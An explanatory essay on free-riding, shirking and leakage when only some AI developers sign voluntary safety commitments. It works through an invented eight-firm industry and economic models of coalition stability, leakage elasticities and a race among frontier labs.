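# Free-Riding and Leakage When Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Bind Only Some Firms

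## What it means for a safety commitment to leak

Voluntary AI safety commitments are promises that AI developers make, without being legally required to, about how they will build, test, secure or release their systems. Governments and companies have used them since 2023 to address risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons, and AI systems that act outside human control. Usually only a handful of large firms sign. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists seven that made commitments at the White House in July 2023. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. Firms that don't sign can carry on as before, which raises two worries familiar from arguments over pollution and climate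 agreements. These firms may benefit from an agreement without accepting its restrictions, which economists call free-riding, and the risky activity that signatories give up may move to them, which is called leakage.

An invented industry of eight AI developers helps keep the terms apart. The three large ones, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each have 30 percent of the industry's computing power. The other five, including Dogwood and Elm, have 2 percent each. The large firms sign an agreement to let an outside laboratory test whether their models can help someone break into computer networks, and to refuse customers who want that kind of help. The five smaller firms sign no agreement.

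### Why so few firms sign

*Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash's (2013) review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, uses "voluntary" to mean that no state mandate requires a firm to join. A programme is therefore still voluntary when customers, activists or officials put heavy pressure on firms to take part. Even if Alder signed because a minister telephoned, its commitment is voluntary.

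Governments ask few firms for voluntary safety commitments, partly because few build the systems that worry governments most. The White House aimed its 2023 commitments at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which only a few companies could train. Large firms also have their own reasons to commit first. Potoski and Prakash point out that an accident at one company can damage a whole industry's reputation, and that large or profitable firms have the most to lose when it does. Smaller firms tend to be wary because the same obligations can cost them more to fulfil.

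Agreements that demand more also tend to attract fewer firms. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, a study of voluntary programmes at the US Environmental Protection Agency, treat a programme's benefit as depending on both how much it demands and how many firms join. Strict rules put off firms that expect little reward for following them, while loose rules attract more members but change less. Signatories may also want some firms to stay out, since customers can't use membership to identify the careful firms if every firm belongs. So the gap in membership often results from asking for something substantial, and not simply from a failure of persuasion.

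### Free-riding, shirking and leakage

Delmas and Keller (2005), in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, describe free-riding as one firm benefiting from another's actions without sharing the cost. Suppose the tests at Alder, Birch and Cedar prevent an attack that would have turned the public against AI companies in general. Elm benefits as much as anyone, though it paid nothing for the tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of risks from AI, finds the same temptation among developers, who can rely on one another's safety spending, and among countries, which gain when others restrict dangerous capabilities but would rather keep their own advantage. Elm can free-ride without changing its behaviour, and if it sells only what it would have sold anyway, there is no leakage.

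Shirking happens inside the agreement, as when Birch signs, is praised for it and skips the tests. Potoski and Prakash report several explanations in the literature: nobody monitors or punishes the firm, its managers feel no pressure from shared norms, or it lacks the staff and information to do what it promised. They treat the shirker as a free-rider on its fellow members, which is accurate when only one firm shirks. But if all three signatories skip the tests, the agreement produces no benefit to free-ride on. The signatories also turn no customers away, so no activity moves elsewhere.

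Now suppose that all three firms keep their word, and that Elm gives the same help to every would-be attacker they turn away. The industry is as dangerous as before. Nobody has shirked, and Elm has gained revenue but has no safety improvement to free-ride on. This is leakage on its own, and it calls for different remedies. Auditors can catch shirking, but they can do little about leakage and may even add to it, since a firm that starts keeping its promise also starts turning away customers, who may then go to Elm.

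### The leakage rate

The term "leakage" is best known from climate policy. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, gives an example in its report *Land Use, Land-Use Change and Forestry*. If a forest is fenced off to stop felling and people are given nothing else to do, they will fell trees in the surrounding area. The IPCC adds that the term can mislead, because it suggests a drip from a pipe when the flows can be large and predictable.

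The usual measure of leakage, from the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), is the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. In the invented industry, one unit of risky activity is a thousand occasions on which a model helps someone attack a network. The signatories cut their activity from 200 units to 100, which causes the other firms to add 30.

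Leakage rate = rise outside ÷ reduction inside = 30 ÷ 100 = 30 percent

Net reduction = reduction inside × (1 − leakage rate) = 100 × 0.7 = 70 units

A leakage rate of 100 percent means the agreement has only moved the activity, and a higher rate means it has increased the total. The IPCC cites a 2005 modelling study by Babiker in which the carbon leakage rate ranged from 25 to 130 percent, depending on the assumptions about production and competition. It also notes other studies that found the highest rates unlikely under real conditions. None of these numbers carries over to AI, but their spread shows how much an estimate of leakage can depend on the model's assumptions.

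The calculation also treats every unit as equally harmful, which may be wrong. If Elm keeps no records and cannot spot an attack in progress, each unit there might do twice the damage of a unit at Alder, and the 30 extra units would cancel 60 units' worth of the improvement. If each did a little over three times the damage, the agreement would do no good, even though there would be 70 fewer units in total.

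The leakage rate can also be negative. If Elm begins to test its models because the large firms do, and its risky activity drops by 10 units, leakage is minus 10 percent and the total reduction is 110 units. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way this can happen. As chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those other companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's influence and gives no figures for the effect.

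### What would have happened anyway

The example gave the 30 units of leakage, but an observer of a real industry would have to estimate them. Suppose the five smaller firms stood at 40 units before the agreement and at 90 a year later. Elm and the others were growing quickly and would have reached 60 without any agreement, so only the other 30 units are leakage. A critic who counted the whole rise of 50 units would report a leakage rate of 50 percent instead of 30 percent.

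|  | Before | A year later, without the agreement | A year later, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Other firms | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 240 | 260 | 190 |

The middle column is the counterfactual, which nobody can observe because it never happened, but the definitions depend on it. CEESE's *Carbon leakage* reproduces the International Energy Agency's definition, which counts only an increase "as a result of" the policy. The reduction inside the policy's scope also requires a comparison. IPBES's glossary entry *leakage effect*, which takes its text from the IPCC, measures that reduction "relative to a baseline". A before-and-after comparison can overstate or understate leakage. If the smaller firms would have shrunk without the agreement but stayed level because of it, there would be leakage with no visible rise.

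The baseline is unusually hard to establish in AI because there are few developers, their products change within months, and their plans are mostly secret. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company had ever seen the original date. The post is hostile in tone, though it accepts that something probably did move. Its objection still holds, because an outsider who cannot tell how much a signatory held back lacks the denominator needed to calculate the leakage rate.

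Climate policy officials often avoid the difficulty by speaking of leakage risk. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* explains that they usually judge this risk by how much an industry trades across borders and how much it emits per unit of product. A rough equivalent for AI might combine how easily customers can switch developers with how much a commitment adds to a signatory's costs. Such an index could show where leakage is plausible, but not that it had occurred. Resources for the Future also observes that the vaguer term "leakage risk" gives policymakers considerable latitude.

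### Promises about conduct and promises about pace

The agreement among Alder, Birch and Cedar concerns conduct, meaning how a firm builds, tests or secures its models. So do most of the promises in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023, which include red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) and protecting unreleased models against theft. A pace commitment is a promise to slow, pause or cap the development of capabilities. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes both kinds. His conduct proposal is for outside evaluators to work inside each company with employee-like access, and his pace proposal is for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress. He defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe, and says he does not mean halting training.

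A conduct commitment mainly displaces customers and products. The people Alder refuses go to Elm, and some harmless customers may follow if the tests delay new models or the safeguards block legitimate work. Alder still has the better technology. A pace commitment puts that lead at risk. If the three large firms agree to train nothing bigger for six months, they don't have to turn away any customers, but Elm has six months to catch up.

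A commitment leaks only if Elm moves faster, or attempts something riskier, because the others have stopped. If Elm carries on at its old speed, the gap narrows, but that isn't leakage because Elm does nothing it would not have done otherwise. The narrowing gap still makes the promise harder to keep. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its own pause in September 2026 put it at a competitive disadvantage. According to a Fudan University summary of a 2026 Anthropic report, a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without achieving its safety aims, so the report makes any pause conditional on others stopping too.

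That condition is hard to arrange. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition, profit and presidential opposition among the obstacles to acting on it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that competition law may be another. Commitments about conduct face these obstacles less than commitments about pace do, although the two are not sharply distinct, because thorough testing also takes time.

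### How activity moves

Customers are the most direct route for leakage, since they can switch companies the same day. Models and methods can also spread. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a customer whom Alder refuses may not need another company at all. Elm might also use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of Alder's, to serve the people Alder turned away. Much of this copying would happen without any agreement. The spread of capabilities in general is called diffusion, and only the part that an agreement causes is leakage.

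A safety commitment can leak through the price of computing power. The IPCC describes a similar effect for fuel, in which some countries burn less, the world price falls, and others burn more. If Alder, Birch and Cedar put off a large training run, specialised chips may become cheaper to rent, and Elm may be able to train a model it could not have afforded before.

The remaining route is through staff and investment. Researchers who joined Alder to build the most capable systems may leave for a firm that still builds them, and investors may follow. A company can try to keep its staff by giving them other work. During its delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

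### Large outsiders, and how to count coverage

Firms outside an agreement can be large, although the examples so far have all been small. Microsoft was one of the seven companies that made commitments in 2023, but its chief executive attended the White House meeting on the 2026 accord and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A firm of any size can be a signatory to one agreement and a non-signatory to another. A much smaller non-signatory, such as Elm, is a fringe firm.

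Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that signatories account for, and it depends on what one counts. Suppose Elm, despite its modest computing power, has built a model as good at breaking into networks as those of the three large firms.

| Measure | Alder, Birch and Cedar sign | Cedar stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 3 of 8 (38 percent) | 2 of 8 (25 percent) |
| Computing power | 90 percent | 60 percent |
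| Firms with the dangerous capability | 3 of 4 (75 percent) | 2 of 4 (50 percent) |

For a promise not to train larger models, computing power is probably the most informative of these measures, and Cedar's absence is a serious gap. For a promise to refuse to help hackers, capability matters more, because one capable firm outside the agreement may be enough to serve everyone the signatories turn away. Counting firms also misses the models that signatories' commitments don't cover. Where the White House commitments of 2023 mention particular models, they apply only to those more powerful than the company's current best, so a signatory could release a weaker model without the promised red-teaming and not break its commitment.

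## Economic models of who joins an agreement and who stays out

Whether Cedar signs depends partly on what it expects Alder and Birch to do if it refuses. If they would go ahead without it, Cedar can free-ride, but if they would give up, there will be no agreement at all. Economists have modelled this choice since the early 1980s, first for cartels and later for environmental treaties and for industries that promise to pollute less. The models help to identify which facts about an industry determine who joins, although some of their assumptions fit AI badly.

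### Self-enforcing agreements

Since no court usually makes a firm stay in a voluntary agreement, economists ask which agreements would hold together anyway. The standard test comes from d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*. They studied a cartel that sets the market price while the firms outside it sell as much as they like at that price. Write M(n) for what each member earns when n firms belong, and O(n) for what each outsider earns. An agreement of n firms is self-enforcing if it meets two conditions:

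No member gains by leaving: M(n) ≥ O(n − 1)

No outsider gains by joining: O(n) ≥ M(n + 1)

Outsiders always earn more than this cartel's members, because they get the high price without restricting their own output. A member may still prefer to stay, because leaving would lower the price and could leave it earning less than before. D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has at least one stable cartel, though it may be small. In their worked example, the only stable cartel has three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

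*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applies the same reasoning to treaties, which no outside party can enforce. *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett, 1995), written for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives a numerical version in which ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each country benefits from the total pollution that all ten remove, and its own costs rise with the square of the amount it removes.

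| Countries in the treaty | Each member gains | Each outsider gains | All ten together gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

The treaty settles at three members. A member that left would still get 4,600, and an outsider that joined would drop from 6,200 to 5,600. The three stay together because members choose their efforts jointly, so each does more when the group grows and less when it shrinks. A country that leaves therefore loses some of the others' effort. This punishment is mild, and the treaty achieves only about 12 percent of the improvement that full cooperation would bring. With other assumptions about costs and benefits, Barrett found stable treaties of every size, from no countries to all of them. When many countries were involved, though, large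 treaties formed only where cooperation added little.

### Joining to avoid a tax

A government can change these incentives by threatening the whole industry. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, begin with two identical firms, each of which earns 100 − (10 − e)², where e is the firm's emissions. Left alone, each firm emits 10 units and earns 100. The government will tax both firms at 4 per unit unless they voluntarily cut their joint emissions to 16.

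If neither firm joins the voluntary agreement, the tax takes effect and each firm cuts its emissions to 8, where cutting another unit would cost more than the tax it saves. Each earns 96 before tax, pays 32 and keeps 64. If both join, they also emit 8 each, but they pay no tax and keep 96. If only one joins, the outsider still emits 10 and earns 100, while the member must cut to 6 to meet the target and earns 84.

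|  | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

An agreement between both firms does not last, because either can leave and earn 100 instead of 96, knowing that the other will make the whole cut. An agreement with one member is stable, because the member would drop from 84 to 64 if it left and the outsider would drop from 100 to 96 if it joined. So exactly one firm joins, the target is met and the outsider earns more, though the model does not determine which firm stays out. The outsider free-rides, but there is no leakage, since it emits the same 10 units as before. Free-riding makes the improvement more expensive, because one firm cutting four units loses 16 in profit, whereas two firms cutting two units each would lose 8 in total.

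A stricter target can lead both firms to join. If the government wants joint emissions of 10, a lone member would have to stop emitting entirely and would earn nothing, while under the tax it would earn 25, so it would quit the agreement. Both firms know that if either left, the other would quit too and both would be taxed, so both stay and earn 75.

For larger industries, Dawson and Segerson prove that the only group size that can both meet the target and last is the smallest one whose members do at least as well as they would under the tax. A firm could leave any larger group without causing the rest to give up. In an industry of eight firms with the same profit formula, a joint target of 64 and the same tax, two members would earn 36 each, less than the 64 each would keep under the tax. Three members would earn about 71.6 each, so three firms join and five stay out.

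The eight firms could also get stuck with no agreement. One firm cannot meet the target alone, so no firm has a reason to join unless it expects two others to join. Dawson and Segerson suggest that firms would probably avoid this outcome because all of them do at least as well with an agreement. That seems reasonable for firms that can talk to one another, but the two conditions do not guarantee it, so it must be assumed separately.

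### Requiring a minimum number of members

Many agreements are not backed by the threat of a tax. In a simple model of such an agreement, ten identical firms each decide whether to join. Each firm that joins makes a safety effort that costs it 3.5 and is worth 1 to every firm in the industry, including itself. If all ten joined, each would gain 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. But a member that leaves saves 3.5 and loses only 1, so it is better off leaving however many others belong, and no firm joins.

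Now suppose the agreement takes effect only if at least four firms sign. With exactly four members, each gains 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, and each of the six outsiders gains 4. A member that left would bring the agreement down and lose its 0.5. An outsider that joined would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, less than the 4 it already gets. The agreement therefore stays at four members, and the industry gains 26 out of a possible 65.

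A rule requiring all ten firms to sign is less believable than one requiring four. If the ten-firm rule were enforced, each firm would lose 6.5 by refusing, and all ten might well sign. But if one refused anyway, the other nine could still gain 5.5 each by going ahead, so they would be tempted to waive the rule, and a firm that expects this can refuse safely. With a requirement of four, three remaining members would each lose 0.5 by carrying on, so they would have every reason to stop. Demanding rules therefore need some way of binding members to call the agreement off if too few firms sign. A later section describes laboratory experiments on how people respond to such rules.

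*The design of voluntary agreements in oligopolistic markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2010) cites a count in which 120 of 122 multilateral environmental agreements had a minimum participation rule, and 22 of those required every negotiating country to ratify. Brau and Carraro knew of no equivalent in agreements among firms.

Brau and Carraro's own model suggests that such a rule could do more among firms than it does in the ten-firm example. It describes a market in which a few identical firms sell the same product and each firm's output affects the price. Joining lowers a firm's expected costs, perhaps because members share technical knowledge or head off regulation, and these savings grow as more firms join. A share of the savings, which they call β, also reaches outsiders. If outsiders get everything that members get (β = 1), nobody joins unless the government sets an industry-wide target of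 the kind that Dawson and Segerson describe. If members keep some of the savings to themselves, a large enough group has lower costs than its rivals and takes sales from them. Beyond a certain size, every remaining firm does better inside than outside, so a rule that gets the agreement to that size brings in the whole industry.

The size needed depends heavily on β. Members have lower production costs than outsiders only when

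number of members > δ ÷ (1 − β)

where δ is the cost that membership adds, as a fraction of the saving it brings. If δ is 0.8 and half of the savings reach outsiders, two members are enough for a cost advantage. If 90 percent of the savings reach outsiders, it takes nine members, and an industry of eight can never get there. The number needed to make joining worthwhile is higher still, since members must also pay for the effort itself.

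For AI, it therefore matters what signatories get that others do not. A government might buy only from signatories, or give only them early warning of attacks. Greater public trust in AI, by contrast, would benefit Elm as much as Alder. But signatories may not want to share exclusive benefits. In Brau and Carraro's model, signatories can earn most when some rivals remain outside at a disadvantage, so they have a motive to keep applicants out. Brau and Carraro therefore recommend that any firm be free to join.

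Garvie and Fausto Panunzi's *Self-Regulation of Pollution* (1997) gives another reason why concentration helps. In its model, consumers pay more for cleaner products, but only a firm with some influence over its price can profit from this. Voluntary codes work best in highly concentrated industries and when the pollutant builds up over time. The market for the most capable AI models is concentrated enough to look promising, but the result also requires customers to know and care which firms are careful.

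### When members pay for enforcement

All of these models assume that a firm that joins also does what it promised. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, point out that this makes the term "self-enforcing" slightly misleading, since it describes whether firms stay in the agreement, not whether they comply. They extended Dawson and Segerson's model by having members pay an independent enforcer, which audits firms at random and fines those that break their promises.

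Making members pay for auditing prevents some agreements from forming, because audits may cost more than members save in tax, but the agreements that do form have more members. In the eight-firm version of the example, three members earn about 71.6 each without enforcement costs. If auditing cost each of them 10, they would be left with 61.6 and would prefer the tax, which leaves them 64. With a fourth member, the required cuts are smaller, and each member earns 84 before paying for audits. The cost of auditing also falls to 7.5 per member, because a firm that has promised less has less to gain by cheating and the enforcer can check it less often. Four therefore becomes the smallest group that can last. If auditing cost more than 32 each even with all eight firms inside, no agreement would form, because each firm would avoid only 32 in tax.

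The extra firm joins because the agreement would collapse without it. Similarly, in the ten-firm example, an audit fee of 1 would turn each member's gain of 0.5 into a loss, so the agreement would need at least five members instead of four. If the government paid for the audits, membership would fall back to four, and fewer firms would share the work.

McEvoy and Stranlund also found that, contrary to a common claim, voluntary agreements are no cheaper to enforce when the independent enforcer and the government are equally good at detecting and punishing violations. There are fewer firms to check, but each has promised a larger cut and needs closer watching. An industry's own enforcer has the advantage only if it can see more than the government or impose heavier penalties. An outside evaluator with an employee's access to an AI company might well see more. However, the White House Accord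 of 2026 has no penalties, and in this model an agreement never forms if its enforcer cannot punish violations.

### Large firms and small ones

Real firms differ in size, and a large one may find it worthwhile to act without any agreement. Suppose one of the ten firms is much bigger than the rest and values each safety effort at 5 instead of 1, perhaps because it has more customers to lose after an accident. It gains 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by acting alone. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a participant with a large enough stake in a shared benefit may provide some of it alone, and that those with small stakes then have little reason to help.

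The other nine firms now receive 1 each without doing anything, which also makes them harder to recruit. Under the rule requiring four members, a small firm would gain 0.5 by joining. If it refused and the agreement failed, it would gain 1, because the large firm would still act. The agreement now needs five members, including the large one, before a small firm does better by joining. The large firm would much prefer such an agreement, since it would gain 21.5 with four partners and only 1.5 alone. But it cannot convincingly threaten to do nothing if the others refuse, because it would lose its own 1.5.

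A firm's size does not always determine whether it joins. When Dawson and Segerson change their example so that one firm would normally emit 10 units and the other 12, with a joint target of 18, either firm could still end up as the only member. Barrett thought differences among countries make it easier to see how a treaty gets started, because some have more to gain by joining, though these differences can also create several stable outcomes where there was one. Dawson and Segerson also quote a 1997 survey in which the European Environment Agency found that small and medium-sized firms often free-ride on agreements made through trade associations. The agency thought this might not harm the environmental results much but could endanger the agreements themselves.

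### How well the models fit AI

These models suit AI well in one respect. D'Aspremont and colleagues concluded that stability depends mainly on how much difference one firm makes by joining or leaving, and in an industry with three dominant developers it makes a great deal. The models fit the threat of regulation less well. In Dawson and Segerson's model, the government is certain to impose the tax as soon as the industry misses the target. Suppose instead that the eight firms expect the tax to follow only some of the time and care about their average earnings.

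| Chance of the tax if the target is missed | Each firm's expected earnings without an agreement | Members needed | Each member earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 64 | 3 | 71.6 |
| 50 percent | 82 | 4 | 84 |
| 25 percent | 91 | 6 | 92.9 |
| 10 percent | 96.4 | No agreement lasts | – |

As the threat of binding rules weakens, firms have less to fear from the agreement failing, so more of them must share the work to make joining worthwhile. If the chance that rules would follow failure is below about 11 percent, even an agreement of all eight firms would not hold. Nobody can reliably estimate this chance for AI, and it surely differs between countries. In the United States, presidential opposition makes it hard to believe that binding rules would automatically follow if the 2026 accord failed. Firms may still sign for other reasons, such as their reputation with customers, but the model's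 result that enough firms will always join to meet the target would then no longer apply.

A threat also works differently if it applies only to outsiders. Brau and Carraro describe a British scheme in which firms that signed climate agreements received an 80 percent reduction in an energy levy. A firm outside such a scheme pays the full levy whatever the members achieve, so it has much less chance to free-ride. An AI law could work similarly by relaxing some requirements for signatories.

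The target is another weak point because AI has no agreed unit of risk. In Dawson and Segerson's model, the government sets a target for total emissions, which it could check without monitoring each firm. Promises to test AI models thoroughly do not add up to an industry total, so no single firm can be sure that its refusal would cause the agreement to fail. Without that certainty, firms' incentives are closer to those of the ten firms before they had a rule. A government could instead set a target it can count, such as the number of developers that accept outside testing, which would amount to a minimum participation rule. But if officials lower the target whenever the industry falls short, firms will learn that they can stay out without consequences.

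The most important difference between carbon and AI agreements is that AI signatories can make up for outsiders only in part. A tonne of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it, so one firm's extra cuts can cancel another's emissions. Some AI risks are partly like this. If each developer has some chance of causing a serious accident, extra care at Alder lowers the total risk even if Elm does nothing. Signatories could also use their models to find and repair software weaknesses before attackers exploit them, which would reduce the harm that Elm's customers can do. But if Alder turns away more hackers, that does not reduce the harm done by the hackers Elm helps.

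Suppose that the two firms in Dawson and Segerson's example could meet the target only if both joined, because the danger depended entirely on the less careful firm. If either stayed out, the tax would be imposed and each would be left with 64 instead of 96. Neither could free-ride, so an agreement between them would be self-enforcing. It would also be very fragile, since a single firm that did not fear the tax, perhaps because it operated in another country, could make the agreement fail.

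Firms that promise to slow down can also make up for outsiders only to a point. Dawson and Segerson note that ten firms emitting 10 units each cannot reach a total of 50 if too few of them take part. With four members, the six outsiders would emit 60 even if the members emitted nothing. Similarly, once Alder, Birch and Cedar have stopped training larger models, they cannot slow down further to make up for Elm.

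## Economic models of how outsiders respond

The outsider in Dawson and Segerson's example free-rides but causes no leakage. Leakage does occur in the cartel model studied by d'Aspremont and colleagues, because firms outside the cartel sell more when it raises the price. Economists can use a simple calculation to find how much of a cut in output such outsiders will offset. Other models treat AI developers as competitors in a race, and in several of these, outsiders slow down when a leader does.

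### How much of a cut smaller firms make up

Suppose that customers buy 1,000 units a month of a risky AI service, 900 of them from Alder, Birch and Cedar and 100 from the five smaller firms. The large firms agree to supply less. The price rises, so some customers stop buying and the smaller firms sell more. The balance between these two responses depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which the smaller firms increase their sales when the price rises by 1 percent. The demand elasticity, η, is the percentage by which customers reduce their purchases in response to the same rise.

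If ε is 2 and η is 1, a 1 percent price rise leads customers to buy 10 fewer units and the smaller firms to sell 2 more. The large firms must therefore have withdrawn 12 units. The smaller firms, which are outside the agreement, replaced 2 of those 12, a leakage rate of 17 percent.

The same steps work for any numbers. Write Q for total sales and s for the smaller firms' share of them. When the price rises by 1 percent:

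Smaller firms sell more by: sεQ ÷ 100

Customers buy less by: ηQ ÷ 100

Signatories must have cut: (sε + η)Q ÷ 100

Dividing the smaller firms' increase by the signatories' cut gives the leakage rate:

L = sε ÷ (sε + η)

| Smaller firms' share (s) | Supply elasticity (ε) | Demand elasticity (η) | Leakage rate (L) | Extra danger outside that cancels the benefit (1/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2 | 1 | 17 percent | 6 times |
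| 30 percent | 4 | 1 | 55 percent | 1.8 times |

The last column allows for outsiders being less careful, as Elm was in the earlier example. Since L units reappear outside for each unit cut, the agreement stops reducing total risk once each displaced unit is 1/L times as risky as a unit that was cut.

The elasticities in this textbook illustration are invented, so the percentages are not estimates for AI. Real estimates would require knowing how quickly smaller developers can expand and how many of the customers refused by signatories give up. If Elm cannot get more chips, ε will be low for a while. If Elm offers an open-weight model, anyone can copy it at almost no extra cost, and leakage approaches 100 percent as long as the model is good enough for the job. The "price" also includes time and trouble. A bored teenager may give up when Alder refuses to help, while a professional criminal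 will look elsewhere. Leakage may therefore be highest among the people an agreement most needs to stop. If η is only 0.2 among professional criminals, the leakage rate in the first row rises from 17 to 50 percent.

The formula applies to small cuts. Leakage is higher for larger cuts because the smaller firms' share of the market grows as the large firms cut back. If the large firms stopped supplying the service and the elasticities stayed the same, leakage would be about 40 percent in the first case and 69 percent in the second. The formula also assumes that each outsider is too small to affect the price. If Cedar stayed out, it would probably expand less than five small firms with the same total sales would, because expanding would lower the price of everything it already sold.

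### How leakage can be negative

Leakage cannot be negative in this model, but the economists Kathy Baylis, Don Fullerton and Daniel Karney described a way it can be in their work on carbon taxes. When a government taxes carbon in one industry, that industry's products become more expensive and customers buy more from other industries, which is ordinary leakage. But the taxed industry also replaces some fuel with labour and capital, for example by installing more efficient machinery. If the economy has a fixed amount of labour and capital, other industries have less of both, so they shrink and emit less. This effect can outweigh ordinary leakage, making total leakage negative.

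Something similar could happen in AI if Alder hired scarce security engineers to carry out its promised tests, leaving fewer for Elm. A promise to train fewer large models could have the opposite effect by freeing chips for Elm to rent, unless Alder used those chips for safety research or serving customers. Both effects should weaken over time as more people train as engineers and manufacturers make more chips.

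### A race among three equal firms

Race models describe a different kind of response, in which a firm speeds up or slows down depending on how its rivals affect its chances of winning. Most have no true fringe, because they include only two competitors or treat all firms as equal.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal AI developers over a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A firm that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but it leaves less time for safety research to make the later, more dangerous models safer. A catastrophe at any firm would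 destroy the value of all three.

Gan asks how much risk an extra month of delay must remove before a firm will accept it. The measure of risk is cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly chances of catastrophe, so that 1 percent a month for a year comes to 12 percent (a probability of about 11 percent). A firm acting alone accepts the delay only if the reduction in hazard is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = (3 × 0.25) + (7.5 × 2 × 0.5) = 8.25 percent

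N is the number of firms, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent, which measures how much the firms dislike waiting. The first term contains N because each firm counts only its own third of the hazard it creates. The second term comes from the contest, where the prize makes up half of what the firms stand to gain (π) and κ measures how much a head start helps. With κ at 7.5 percent a month, a one-year lead multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by 2.5. If one rule bound all three firms, none could gain a lead by obeying it less, and they would accept another month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

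In Gan's model, when none of the three firms slows down, each uses 50 percent of its computing power for research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan then holds one firm to a lower research share and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained firm's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk if only that firm is restrained | Risk if all three have the same limit |
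|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 75 percent |
| 10 percent | 46 percent | 68 percent | 52 percent |
| 5 percent | 44 percent | 65 percent | 40 percent |
| 0.06 percent | 35 percent | 57 percent | 6 percent |

If the three firms decided together, they would all choose a limit of 0.06 percent, which would lengthen the takeoff period to 69 months. When one firm adopts this limit alone, it cuts its research by about 50 percentage points and its two rivals cut theirs by a combined 30 points, so the leakage rate is about minus 60 percent. The lone firm still achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that a rule binding all three would bring.

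This happens partly because the rivals' cuts reduce risk less than they seem to. Computing power keeps growing, so even a firm that halved its research share would finish only about four months later. Gan's model averages the hazards of the three firms, which implies a risk of 61 percent if the rivals had stayed at 50 percent. Their cuts lower it by only another 4 percentage points. Two of the three firms are still racing, and either of them could cause the catastrophe.

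### When rivals slow down and when they speed up

When one firm nearly stops, each rival's chance of winning rises from one third to about one half. It now has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down, but the value of getting further ahead changes too. With Gan's assumed prize, the gain from an extra month's lead, relative to everything the firm has at stake, is proportional to

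p(1 − p) ÷ (1/3 + p)

where p is the firm's chance of winning. This comes to 0.33 when p is one third and 0.30 when p is one half, so a rival that began level has slightly less reason to hurry and slows down.

A firm that is well behind would instead have more reason to hurry. If its chance of winning doubled from 10 to 20 percent, the same expression would rise from 0.21 to 0.30. Such a firm has little to gain from working faster until a leader drops back and gives it a real chance. Gan solves the model only for equal firms, so applying the formula to Elm is an extrapolation, but it suggests that a small outsider may speed up where a large one would slow down.

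The number of firms matters for the same reason. Gan shows that when one of N equal firms slows slightly, its rivals slow too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each firm would have without it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up, causing leakage. With two firms, the prize is always worth enough. With three, it must be worth more than three times as much. Gan assumes it is worth exactly three times as much, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals. With eight, the threshold rises to 48 times.

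### What Gan assumes

These percentages rest on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The 18-month period and the 75 percent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes the size of the prize and then chooses κ so that racing firms devote 50 percent of their computing power to research. Each firm also picks one research share and keeps to it throughout, so it cannot slow down for a few months to see whether others follow. The benefit of delay also depends on safety research being productive. If firms learned nothing from it, going slower would only lengthen the time they spent with dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

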